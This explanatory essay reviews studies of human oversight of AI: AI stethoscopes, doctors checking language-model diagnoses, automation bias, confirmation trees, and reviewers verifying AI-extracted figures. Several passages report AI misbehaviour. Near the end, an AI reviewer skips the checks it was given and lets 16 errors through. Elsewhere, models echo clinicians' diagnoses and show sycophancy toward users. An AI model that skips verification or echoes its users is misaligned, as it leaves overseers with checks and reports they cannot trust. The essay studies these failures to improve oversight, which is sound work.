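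Some valve disease makes little or no noise. The model detected 98% of severe cases of aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the aortic valve that usually produces a distinctive murmur, but only five of 11 cases of severe leakage from the same valve. A GP who replays a recording with no audible murmur is unlikely to correct such a miss.

### Flags that lead to a scan

*Artificial-intelligence-enabled digital stethoscope improves point-of-care screening* (European Heart Journal – Digital Health, February 2026) reports a study of 357 American patients aged 50 or over who were at risk of heart disease. A primary care provider listened to each patient with an ordinary stethoscope. A study coordinator then recorded the patient's heart with a digital one, and an AI analysed the recording. The reference standard combined an echocardiogram with a judgement of whether the recording contained an audible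 murmur.

The AI's sensitivity was 92.3%, twice the 46.2% of the ordinary examination, but its specificity was lower, at 86.9% compared with 95.6%. The sensitivity figures are based on only 13 patients with the disease; the other 344 did not have it. From these figures, we can calculate how many scans each method would have led to if every flagged patient had been sent for one.

| | AI stethoscope | Ordinary stethoscope |
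|---|---|---|
| Cases found, out of 13 | 12 | 6 |
| False flags, out of 344 | 45 | 15 |
| Scans needed | 57 | 21 |
| Share of scans that find a case | 21% | 29% |

The AI would send 36 more patients for a scan. Six would have the disease and 30 would not, so there would be five negative scans for each additional case found. In 1,000 similar patients, there would be about 84 more negative scans and 17 more cases found.

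This tradeoff seems worthwhile, since the disease can lead to heart failure and the scan is harmless. The main obstacle is the limited supply of scans. McDonald and colleagues point out that echocardiograms need relatively expensive equipment and highly skilled operators, who are too few.

The number of extra scans also depends on which doctors the AI is compared with. *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease*, a review, reports a sensitivity of 44% for GPs, close to the figure in this study, but a specificity of only 69%. At that specificity, GPs would have falsely flagged about 107 of the 344 patients, more than twice as many as the AI did.

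With 13 cases, the sensitivity figures are very uncertain. The 95% range runs from 64% to almost 100% for the AI and from 19% to 75% for the ordinary stethoscope. Both methods examined the same patients, so the useful evidence comes from the cases that only one of them found. Those cases must have split six to nil in the AI's favour if the doctors also missed the one case that the AI missed, or seven to one if they caught it. If the methods were equally good, a split that uneven would happen about 3% of the time for six to nil and 7% for seven to one. An earlier version, *Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled Digital Stethoscope Significantly Improves Point-of-Care Screening*, covered 368 patients and gave sensitivities of 94.1% for the AI and 41.2% for the ordinary stethoscope, which would fit 16 and seven of 17 cases.

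In Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, Dannii Dougherty of the National Heart Foundation of Australia also raises concerns that trained coordinators operated the device, so how well it performs when GPs use it is unknown, and that several of the study's authors were current or former employees of the company that developed it.

The requirement for an audible murmur probably helped the AI as well, because silent disease did not count as a case. Earlier murmur-detection programs compared by McDonald and colleagues had found 89–99% of significant aortic stenosis but only 56–66% of significant mitral valve leaks, which are often quieter. In the 357-patient study, both the AI and the doctor could miss a silent leak without lowering their sensitivity.

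### A trial in general practice

An AI stethoscope's accuracy makes no difference if clinicians don't use it. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 205 British general practices to receive AI stethoscopes and training or to carry on as usual. The device tested for signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and valve disease. After a year, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in practices with the device was 0.94 times the rate in the others, with a 95% range of 0.86 to 1.02. The trial therefore found no benefit and nearly ruled out an increase of more than 2%.

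The main reason seems to be that doctors seldom used it. The 972 clinicians who tried the device recorded 12,725 examinations, or about 13 each in a year. By the end, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or rarely used it, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet*. Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, quotes one of the trial's leaders, who said the device added steps to appointments and did not connect well with patients' electronic records.

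Patients who had an AI examination were 2.3 times as likely to receive a heart failure diagnosis as matched patients in the other practices, and 1.9 times as likely to receive one for valve disease. News reports had featured this kind of comparison in August 2025, before the full results came out. StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), a post by the biostatistician Thomas Lumley, explains why it is much weaker evidence. The comparison covers only about half the patients examined with the device, because the researchers could not link the rest to their records, and it depends on how well they matched the two groups. Doctors chose whom to examine and presumably picked patients whose hearts already worried them. More of those patients would have received a diagnosis whatever stethoscope the doctor used.

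### Would a scan have caught the failing AI?

The studies are too different to show that ultrasound works as a check on AI and listening doesn't. The heart-sound experiment measured how doctors responded to an AI that the researchers had sabotaged, while the 357-patient study measured the accuracy of a working AI, and no doctor had to decide whether to believe it. The studies also used different patients, recordings and definitions of disease. Nobody has yet randomly assigned doctors to check the same AI by ear or by ultrasound.

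We can still work out what scans would have done in the experiment's last block. The AI flagged five people with normal hearts, and an echocardiogram would have cleared all five, however much their doctors trusted the AI. The AI also judged five abnormal hearts to be normal, and a clinic that scans only flagged patients would have sent those people home. It would have missed half of the AI's ten errors, slightly more than the 42% missed by the physicians who listened.

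However, the clinic would have had a good chance of discovering the fault. About 21% of the AI's flags in the 357-patient study were correct, so if the AI were still working, 13 flagged patients in a row would have clear scans less than 5% of the time. At the AI's usual flagging rate, a clinic would reach 13 scans after about 80 patients. Somebody would still have to count the scan results, but those don't depend on a doctor's confidence in their own hearing.

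Schlicker and colleagues open their paper with a different example, an AI that suddenly starts to miss murmurs. Scans of flagged patients can't reveal those misses, and the remaining flags might be as accurate as before. If the AI stopped flagging anyone, the clinic would soon notice, because the AI normally flags about one patient in six. If the AI missed only one kind of murmur, the clinic might have to scan some of the cleared patients to find out. In the 357-patient study, only one of the 300 patients the AI cleared had the disease, so it could take many hundreds of scans to distinguish a modest rise in missed cases from chance.

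## Doctors checking a language model's diagnosis

A doctor who checks a diagnosis from a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, usually reads a written account of the patient, then the model's diagnosis and its reasons. The doctor is reviewing the same evidence a second time, unless they examine the patient again or order another test. In several recent studies the model was more accurate than the doctors, so a doctor may replace a correct diagnosis as well as accept a wrong one.

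### Wrong advice after 20 hours of training

In a trial published in NEJM AI in 2026, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested how wrong advice from a language model affects doctors trained to evaluate such advice. An earlier version of the paper, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes the design. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to judge their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

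Physicians who saw the language model's unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who saw flawed recommendations scored 73.3%. The first group ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points for reasoning and 18 for ranking the correct diagnosis first.

Those figures average over all six cases, but only three had wrong recommendations. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians who received wrong advice got about 62% of the affected diagnoses right, compared with about 90% in the other group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT.

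Deference explains only part of this gap. The comparison group had good advice, and no group worked without advice. A physician who spotted a wrong recommendation and ignored it would still have had to find the diagnosis unaided, and would sometimes have failed. The gap therefore overstates the harm of bad advice compared with no advice. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, since everyone took it.

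Fluent writing may make wrong advice harder to resist. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern but found no study that tested it directly.

Some evidence from real consultations suggests that doctors don't simply copy a model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes from a trial in which some doctors had a chatbot's help and others did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. But the researchers planted no errors in that analysis, so it can't show how the doctors would have responded to a wrong diagnosis.

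### A traffic light from three other models

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) then tested a remedy on 72 physicians with AI training. The set-up was similar, with a newer version of ChatGPT and deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw its accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating of the recommendation with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

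The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% range 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain from something a hospital could automate, although the range is wide. The trial tested both cues together, so we can't tell which one worked. I guess it was the traffic light, if only because a doctor can't tell from a general accuracy figure which three cases to doubt.

A traffic light adds a second reading by three other models but no new evidence about the patient, so it helps only if those models don't make the same mistake. The researchers had planted these errors, so the other models had no particular reason to make them too. Errors that a language model makes by itself may be harder for other models to spot. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a comparison by Zöller and colleagues on 2,133 written cases, in which different models' errors resembled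 one another more than they resembled physicians' errors. A fair test of the traffic light would use recommendations that ChatGPT had got wrong by itself.

### An AI that chooses its own tests

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 physicians, the median score was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

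Microsoft reported much larger gaps in the journal Science on 22 October 2026. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), its system, MAI-DxO, decides what to ask the patient, orders tests based on the answers, and revises its hypotheses as results come in. 박 (2026) reports the results in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time. General physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

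*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the simulation. The physician or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, such as a 29-year-old woman admitted with a sore throat, swelling near the tonsils and bleeding. Another language model, the "gatekeeper", holds the full case file and releases a finding only in response to a specific question or test order, so a request for "blood work" is too vague. When the physician or AI commits to a diagnosis, a third model compares it with the published one and accepts it if the treatment would be largely the same.

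MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, the second picks the tests that would best distinguish between them, and the third looks for evidence against the most likely disease. The fourth objects to expensive tests of little value, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

So the 83% and 36% measure both gathering evidence and interpreting it. A physician who never ordered the decisive scan would fail even if they could read one well. In Goh's trial, everyone read the same complete cases, and the model led by 16 points, compared with 33 and 47 points for MAI-DxO. Choosing the evidence may account for part of the difference, but the models and cases also differed.

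A doctor who reviews MAI-DxO's diagnosis by reading its notes sees only the findings it requested. If it didn't request information about foreign travel, the notes will contain no travel history, and nothing in them will look wrong. The doctor can still get new evidence by asking the patient.

The simulation favors the AI in some respects. The physicians were generalists, and 박 cites the news site TechCrunch's objection that hospitals would normally send cases this hard to specialists or a team. No one examined a patient, either. When somebody ordered a test that the published case did not mention, the gatekeeper invented a result consistent with the rest of the file. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses for the 2025 version found eight potentially problematic and none that gave away the diagnosis, so leaks probably don't explain the gap. Microsoft has begun a study with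 real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

### When overriding the model lowers accuracy

Take 100 emergency cases on which the AI is right 80 times and a physician, working alone, 47 times. If their mistakes are unrelated, the cases divide like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 38 | 9 |
| Physician wrong | 42 | 11 |

The physician's own answer would correct the AI's diagnosis in nine cases and replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one in 42. If the physician overrode the AI in a third of each group, the hospital would gain three correct diagnoses and lose 14, and accuracy would fall from 80% to 69%. To raise accuracy, the physician would have to be almost five times as likely to override the AI when the physician is right as when the AI is right.

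A physician with new evidence might override the AI selectively, for instance only when they know of a drug that the case notes omit. People who have only the same information as the AI seem to be much less selective. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten sets of judgements on tasks that included spotting skin cancer, growths in the bowel and faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people's first answers differed from the AI's, they kept their own in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong, but also in 66% of the cases where it was right.

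Participants were therefore only 1.2 times as likely to reject the AI's advice when it was wrong as when it was right. They would have needed a ratio of about 1.6 to match the accuracy of the AI alone, because the AI was right and the person wrong in 21% of all cases, while the reverse was true in 13%. By these averages, participants who stuck to their own answers kept about 10 correct answers in every 100 cases and missed 14 that the AI had right. Many participants were members of the public, and the balance between gains and losses varied by task, so the figures don't describe doctors in particular.

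The broadest evidence on doctors working with language models is a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in npj Digital Medicine. According to a summary by Amoei and colleagues, doctor and model together did not reliably do better than whichever of the two was better alone. That standard is demanding, but it is the right one for deciding whether a human check improves on the model. Most trials look more encouraging because they compare doctors who have the model with doctors who don't. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports that clinicians scored 75% on average without the model and 82% or 85% with it, depending on whether the clinician or the model answered first. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either score with the model's help.

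### Counting the errors that doctor and model share

Two equally accurate models can differ widely in how much their errors overlap with a doctor's. Amoei and colleagues propose that every hospital measure this overlap with a paired-error audit before adopting a model. In the audit, the doctor records a diagnosis before seeing the model's, a fixed version of the model gets the same information, and reviewers score both diagnoses against a reference standard.

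Their worked example is an invented audit of 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| Doctor wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The doctor is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71%, of cases. In the audit, both were wrong in 1.5% of cases, 2.1 times the rate expected by chance. The 95% range for that 1.5% is 0.9% to 2.5%, which is entirely above 0.71%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck.

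An overlap in errors of twice chance weakens the check only modestly. The model is wrong in 7.5% of cases, and the doctor alone would be right in 6.0% of cases where the model is wrong, measured as a share of all cases. A doctor who judges independently could therefore catch 80% of the model's errors, compared with 90.5% if their errors were unrelated. The doctor's willingness to contradict the model could easily matter more than this difference, and measuring it requires a second audit in which doctors use the model.

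Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if its errors overlap with the doctor's more than, for example, 1.2 times as often as chance would predict. That looks impractically strict. They calculate that a doctor and model with completely unrelated errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000, because shared errors are rare. An audit of 1,000 cases would turn up only about seven by chance. A hospital would do better to limit the share of serious errors that both miss, which Amoei and colleagues also recommend, though that needs a large sample too.

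No hospital appears to have published a count of how often its own doctors and a language model are both wrong. Berger's averages allow a rough estimate for the ten mixed tasks. The AI was wrong in 23% of cases, people were wrong in about 31%, and both were wrong in about 10%, which is 1.4 times the 7% expected if their errors were independent. Some of the excess comes from pooling easy tasks with hard ones. In mammography, Amoei and colleagues cite evidence that tumours that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

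The overlap can also change after the audit. A new version of the model may be more accurate on average but make more mistakes on the cases doctors also get wrong, or the doctors may learn to defer to it. Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to repeat the count on samples from practice and after every important update.

### The model copies the doctor too

Asking the doctor to answer first, the form of cognitive forcing that failed with heart sounds, is meant to keep the doctor's judgement independent of the model's. But Everett and colleagues found that it can make the model's judgement depend on the doctor's.

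Seventy US clinicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. In one group, the model gave its diagnoses first. In the other, clinicians wrote down their answers and then pasted them into the model along with the case. The model was instructed to ignore those answers while forming its own view, then compare the two.

The researchers later examined 58 cases, 29 from each group. The model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 14 cases (48%) when it answered second and in one case (3%) when it answered first. With so few cases, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. The recommended next steps overlapped completely in 52% of cases when the model answered second and 24% when it answered first.

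Language models tend to agree with their users, partly because training rewards answers that people like. A clinician who types in three diagnoses and sees the model return all three may feel that an independent colleague has confirmed them. Of the clinicians who answered first, 97% said that the model's recommendations increased their confidence in their own list, but that extra confidence had no basis where the model had copied the list.

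The remedy seems simple. The hospital's software can send the case to the model without the doctor's answer, store the result, and show it only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis. When the two answers are compared afterward, agreement is some evidence that the diagnosis is right, because neither answer influenced the other.

Order made no significant difference to the overall scores, which were 85% when the model went first and 82% when the clinician did, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. The model-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model was more accurate than the unaided clinicians, and nobody had tampered with its advice, so anything that made people follow it more closely would have raised their scores. The result therefore doesn't show that seeing the model's answer first is safer. The physicians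 in Qazi's study, who received wrong advice half the time, would have done better by following it less closely.

Clinicians caught some errors. One noticed that the model had described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. The model agreed as soon as the clinician pointed this out. An error like that is easy to catch because the contradiction is in the case notes. But after clinicians had seen the model's second opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases, while they rose in 36%.

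### Sending disagreements to another person

If people are poor at deciding when to believe an AI, a hospital can use a procedure that doesn't require them to. Berger and colleagues studied one called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

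For a yes-or-no question, let h be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI, and suppose that all their errors are unrelated. The tree reaches the right answer if the first person and the AI are both right, or if just one of them is right and the second person sides with that one:

accuracy = ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

If people are right 80% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time, the tree is right about 93% of the time (0.72 + 0.064 + 0.144), which is better than either alone. If people are right only 70% of the time, the tree's accuracy falls to 87%, below the AI's 90%, and the hospital would do better to use the AI alone.

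In general, the tree beats the AI alone if the AI's odds of being right are lower than the square of a person's odds. Someone who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, so the tree helps with any AI that is right less than about 94% of the time (odds of 16 to 1). Physicians who are right less than half the time, as in Microsoft's study, can't improve on a more accurate AI this way. They would need to be specialists or have new evidence.

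Berger and colleagues tested the tree by recombining more than 41,000 judgements that people had already made. It beat the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and decides, on all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The advantage came from how the two methods settled disagreements:

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | AI was right | AI was wrong |
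|---|---|---|
| Advised person ended with the right answer | 34% | 80% |
| Tie-breaker chose the right answer | 71% | 47% |

People who had already formed an opinion seldom changed it, whether they or the AI was right. People new to the case sided with a correct AI more often, since they had no opinion to defend. This reluctance to change an opinion seems to contradict Qazi's findings, but his physicians could read the AI's advice before making up their minds. The veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional diagnosis first were similarly reluctant to change it.

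The right-hand column shows that when the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 percentage points less accurate than people with advice, and 17 points less accurate than people with no AI. If the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, nobody looks again. When the first person was right, the tie-breaker still sided with the AI's mistake more than half the time, because cases that an AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. The tree gained about 10 points when the AI was right, so on these averages it stops being worthwhile if the AI's accuracy falls to roughly 53%. A hospital that used the tree with the failing heart-sound AI would have made matters worse, although the sudden rise in tie-breaks would have been hard to overlook.

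Tie-breaking also takes staff, since between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person, depending on the task. Amoei and colleagues also recommend sending disagreements to an independent second clinician, and in their invented audit 14% of cases would need one. A hospital can save its most experienced doctors for this role. In the datasets where the same people had judged cases with and without advice, people of middling ability did 9.7 points better in a tree with a strong tie-breaker than with the AI's advice, but 3.3 points worse in a tree with a weak one.

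Nobody ran the tree live in this study. A real tie-breaker would know that a colleague and an AI had disagreed, which might prompt more care. The tie-breaker would probably also want to see both answers, but showing them would bring back the problem the tree is meant to avoid.

### Whether checkers lose their skill

All these arrangements depend on people who can still do the job unaided. The most discussed evidence that doctors may lose this ability is the colonoscopy study mentioned at the start, which Budzyń and colleagues published in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology in 2025. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI with 648 that doctors did without its help in the three months after. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the six-point fall in the detection rate, but with samples of this size the true fall could be anywhere from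 about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points.

Critics have pointed to workload, since tired or hurried doctors may miss more. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those that used AI, up from 795.

Even if the AI was responsible, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because the doctors were experienced and three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over years. They may have got used to waiting for the software to mark a growth on the screen, and searched less actively when it was off. Such a lapse of attention might disappear after a few weeks without AI, while a lost skill would need retraining. The study did not follow the doctors long enough to tell which had happened. The result also may not apply to doctors who use language models, because finding growths on live video is a different task from reasoning about a written case.

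A small loss in people's accuracy could still matter a great deal. In the tree example, people were right 80% of the time, the AI 90%, and the two together 93%. If people's accuracy fell to 75%, the combined accuracy would fall to 90%, no better than the AI alone, and people would add nothing on average.

In both the tree and the paired-error audit, doctors judge cases before they see the AI's answer, which gives them regular practice and gives the hospital a running record of their unaided accuracy. Whether the practice is enough to preserve their skill is uncertain. Berger and colleagues cite studies in education where students learned less because they relied too heavily on AI, and others where people benefited from using it intermittently or attempting a problem themselves first.

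## Reviewers checking AI answers against documents

When an AI copies a number from a company report, a reviewer can usually check it in a minute by opening the report. Finding out whether a doctor or a model was right about a diagnosis may take further tests or several months. Checking the number requires little expertise, and the right answer is on the page, so researchers can use tasks like this to study other reasons why people miss errors, such as the effort of checking and the persuasiveness of the AI's text.

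### Typing in the right number

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran the experiment behind the *International AI Safety Report*'s finding about effort. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables of emissions, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures attributed to the AI by hand, so that they could control which ones were wrong.

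They varied three things at random:

- Half the participants had to type in the right number whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to click.
- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers scored only the last seven figures, four of which were wrong. People who had to type in a correction rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, than those who only clicked. In an earlier version of the paper, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) reported overall accuracy of 68% for those who typed corrections and 66% for those who only clicked, but the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. The extra step therefore made people more accepting without making them less accurate overall. One possible reason is that people can't reject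 a figure on a hunch if they have to supply a better one. Whether requiring corrections does harm depends on how much worse a missed error is than a wrong rejection.

The bonus and the first three figures made no meaningful difference. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation, and their answers predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. People sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

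The experiment favoured sceptics because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. Someone who rejected all seven without looking would have scored 57%. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, a readiness to reject its answers could easily lower accuracy, so the result doesn't mean that a company should hire sceptics.

The kind of error mattered much more than any of the three treatments. Participants caught 82% of errors in which the AI had apparently garbled a number, and about 77% of errors in which it had taken a number from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the task's rules about which emissions count, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% accepted a correct figure in one table, where seeing why it was right required knowing two ways to account for purchased electricity. Having the document open makes copying errors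 easy to catch, but it helps much less when reviewers don't understand what the numbers mean.

### An explanation in place of the source

Checking a long document takes time, so many AI tools offer reviewers something shorter. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the options with 162 online participants, who judged answers that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers matched the wrong answers to the right ones in format and detail, so style did little to help participants tell them apart.

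One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked most relevant, and the third saw a language model's explanation of the answer. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the reported averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
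| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the explanation group was clearly worse at catching wrong answers. Its overall accuracy was still comparable because most answers were right and it accepted nearly all of those. The escape rate, which is the share of all answers that were wrong but passed the check, shows this difference better. It was about 18% in the explanation group, 8% in the group with the article and 6% in the group with the paragraphs.

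The design put explanations at a disadvantage in two ways. First, the researchers instructed the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones (it sometimes objected anyway), but told participants that it would explain whether the answer was correct. Second, participants who saw explanations could not open the article, so they had to decide whether to approve an answer using only the answer itself and an argument for it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would prefer an explanation to a source if they could also open the source, but it does suggest that a tool shouldn't offer the explanation alone.

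The gap was largest for lists and summaries. For short facts such as a location, the type of help made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants given explanations trusted them no more than other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs, but they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, rating their trust in it at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among people given the article.

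Fluency may be part of the reason. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research finding that people tend to judge text as true when it is easy to process, and points out that language models write fluently whether or not they are accurate. Reviewers who are used to spotting careless work by its prose lose that clue. But Irons and colleagues didn't vary fluency. All three groups read polished text, and they differed in whether the text argued for the answer.

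### Help that reduced useful corrections

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied help with harder judgements, many of them about how AI systems behave. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions. Some questions asked whether an AI had been deceptive in a transcript or whether a plan for a robot was unsafe, and others tested factual knowledge. For each question, they took the most common answer among three raters.

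Some raters worked unaided. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order, with nothing to indicate which one the model preferred. Overall accuracy barely moved, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The published percentages imply the following split:

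| Correct answers per 100 questions | Unaided | With candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| On the 34.7 that the model got wrong | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| On the 65.3 that the model got right | 49.8 | 54.6 |
| Total | 62.5 | 61.7 |

If the raters' job is to correct the model, only the first row counts, because the model had already answered the questions in the second row correctly. By that standard, the help reduced the raters' value by more than 40%. Error overlap, which a paired-error audit measures in hospitals, rose from about 1.7 to 2.1 times the level expected by chance.

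Showing raters several candidates seldom helped them notice when the model's top choice was wrong, though that was the aim. When the top choice was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked a listed candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about lying and 16% on a set about emotional intelligence, which is worse than picking at random.

A second kind of help used Google's Gemini, which split each question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but on questions that Gemini got wrong on its own, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The method is meant to save raters' effort for the uncertain parts, but on questions about culture, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts. Both kinds of help also made raters worse at recognising unsafe detailed plans. Unaided raters judged 89.7%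 of these correctly, compared with 81.2% of those who saw candidate answers and 84.9% of those who saw divided questions.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They recruited raters for each condition in separate studies, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The "wrong" questions are those the model got wrong when answering alone, but raters didn't always see that answer. On some factual questions, the model could search the web when answering alone but not when helping, and on one such set the candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26 points. They also found and fixed a software fault that had discarded about a quarter of the unaided answers to one set of questions, but almost none of the answers given with Gemini's help. I trust the direction of the result, which was the same for two models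 and two kinds of help, more than its exact size.

Shi and colleagues point to a more promising approach from earlier work, in which raters who received search results and evidence without the model's verdict relied on the AI more appropriately. The three paragraphs in the animal experiment provided this kind of help, and the people who saw them caught the most errors.

### The price of checking

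Why would people accept a wrong answer when they could check it? Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that they are making a choice, though perhaps not a conscious one. They weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from being right. This is the organisation's calculation of when a check pays, made with the reviewer's own numbers. The reviewer checks when:

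believed error rate × chance of finding an error × loss to the reviewer > effort of checking

The consequences of an error and the effort of checking can differ between the reviewer and the organisation. An error that costs a company $10,000 may lead to one awkward conversation for the reviewer, who does all the checking.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this theory in five experiments with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. In easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In difficult mazes, where working out the route alone took more effort, explanations reduced these mistakes, and more so when they were easier to understand. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a right answer earned them more money. In the last experiment, participants placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was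 harder and when the explanation was easier to follow.

In the animal experiment, by contrast, explanations made people more accepting of errors. Someone with a maze on the screen can check the explanation against it, but participants who read about threatened animals had nothing to compare the explanation with, so it made the answer easier to accept without making it easier to check.

The effect of money also has to be reconciled with Beck's finding that a bonus made no difference. That bonus was small, and only one person in ten could win it. Beck and colleagues also suspect that their participants were already trying hard. Extra effort wouldn't help much with the errors they missed most, because spotting those required an understanding of emissions accounting.

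If the theory is right, a false belief about the error rate should be enough to stop people from checking. Lijo tested this prediction on a misinformed AI reviewer rather than on people. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked drafts that each contained nine financial figures against company filings. The instructions set the time to look up a line at three minutes and the time lost to a missed error at ten hours. Checking all nine figures therefore takes 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27 ÷ 600).

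The drafts were wrong 30% of the time. When the instructions gave the error rate as 3%, the reviewing model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, which was sensible given that number. In another 40 reviews, the instructions added that claims about the drafter's record were unverified. In 26 of these, the model described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. Across all the reviews in this experiment, the model looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure 20 times, and it corrected the figure each time. All 16 errors that got through were in reviews where the model had not looked up such a line.

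An AI that follows the prices in its instructions is poor evidence of how people behave, but it does show that a check can fail even when the reviewer would recognise every error on sight. Before the AI in the heart-sound experiment began to fail, the physicians had also heard a high accuracy figure for it, 96%, but they still listened to the recordings.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Reviewers who do look can still miss an error because they have stopped expecting one. People searching for something miss a larger share of cases when it is rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. After 200 correct figures in a row, a reviewer is likely to search less thoroughly and to assume a slightly odd number is fine. Naito cites research on this effect and argues that judging AI output takes less effort as models improve largely because reviewers skip part of the work.

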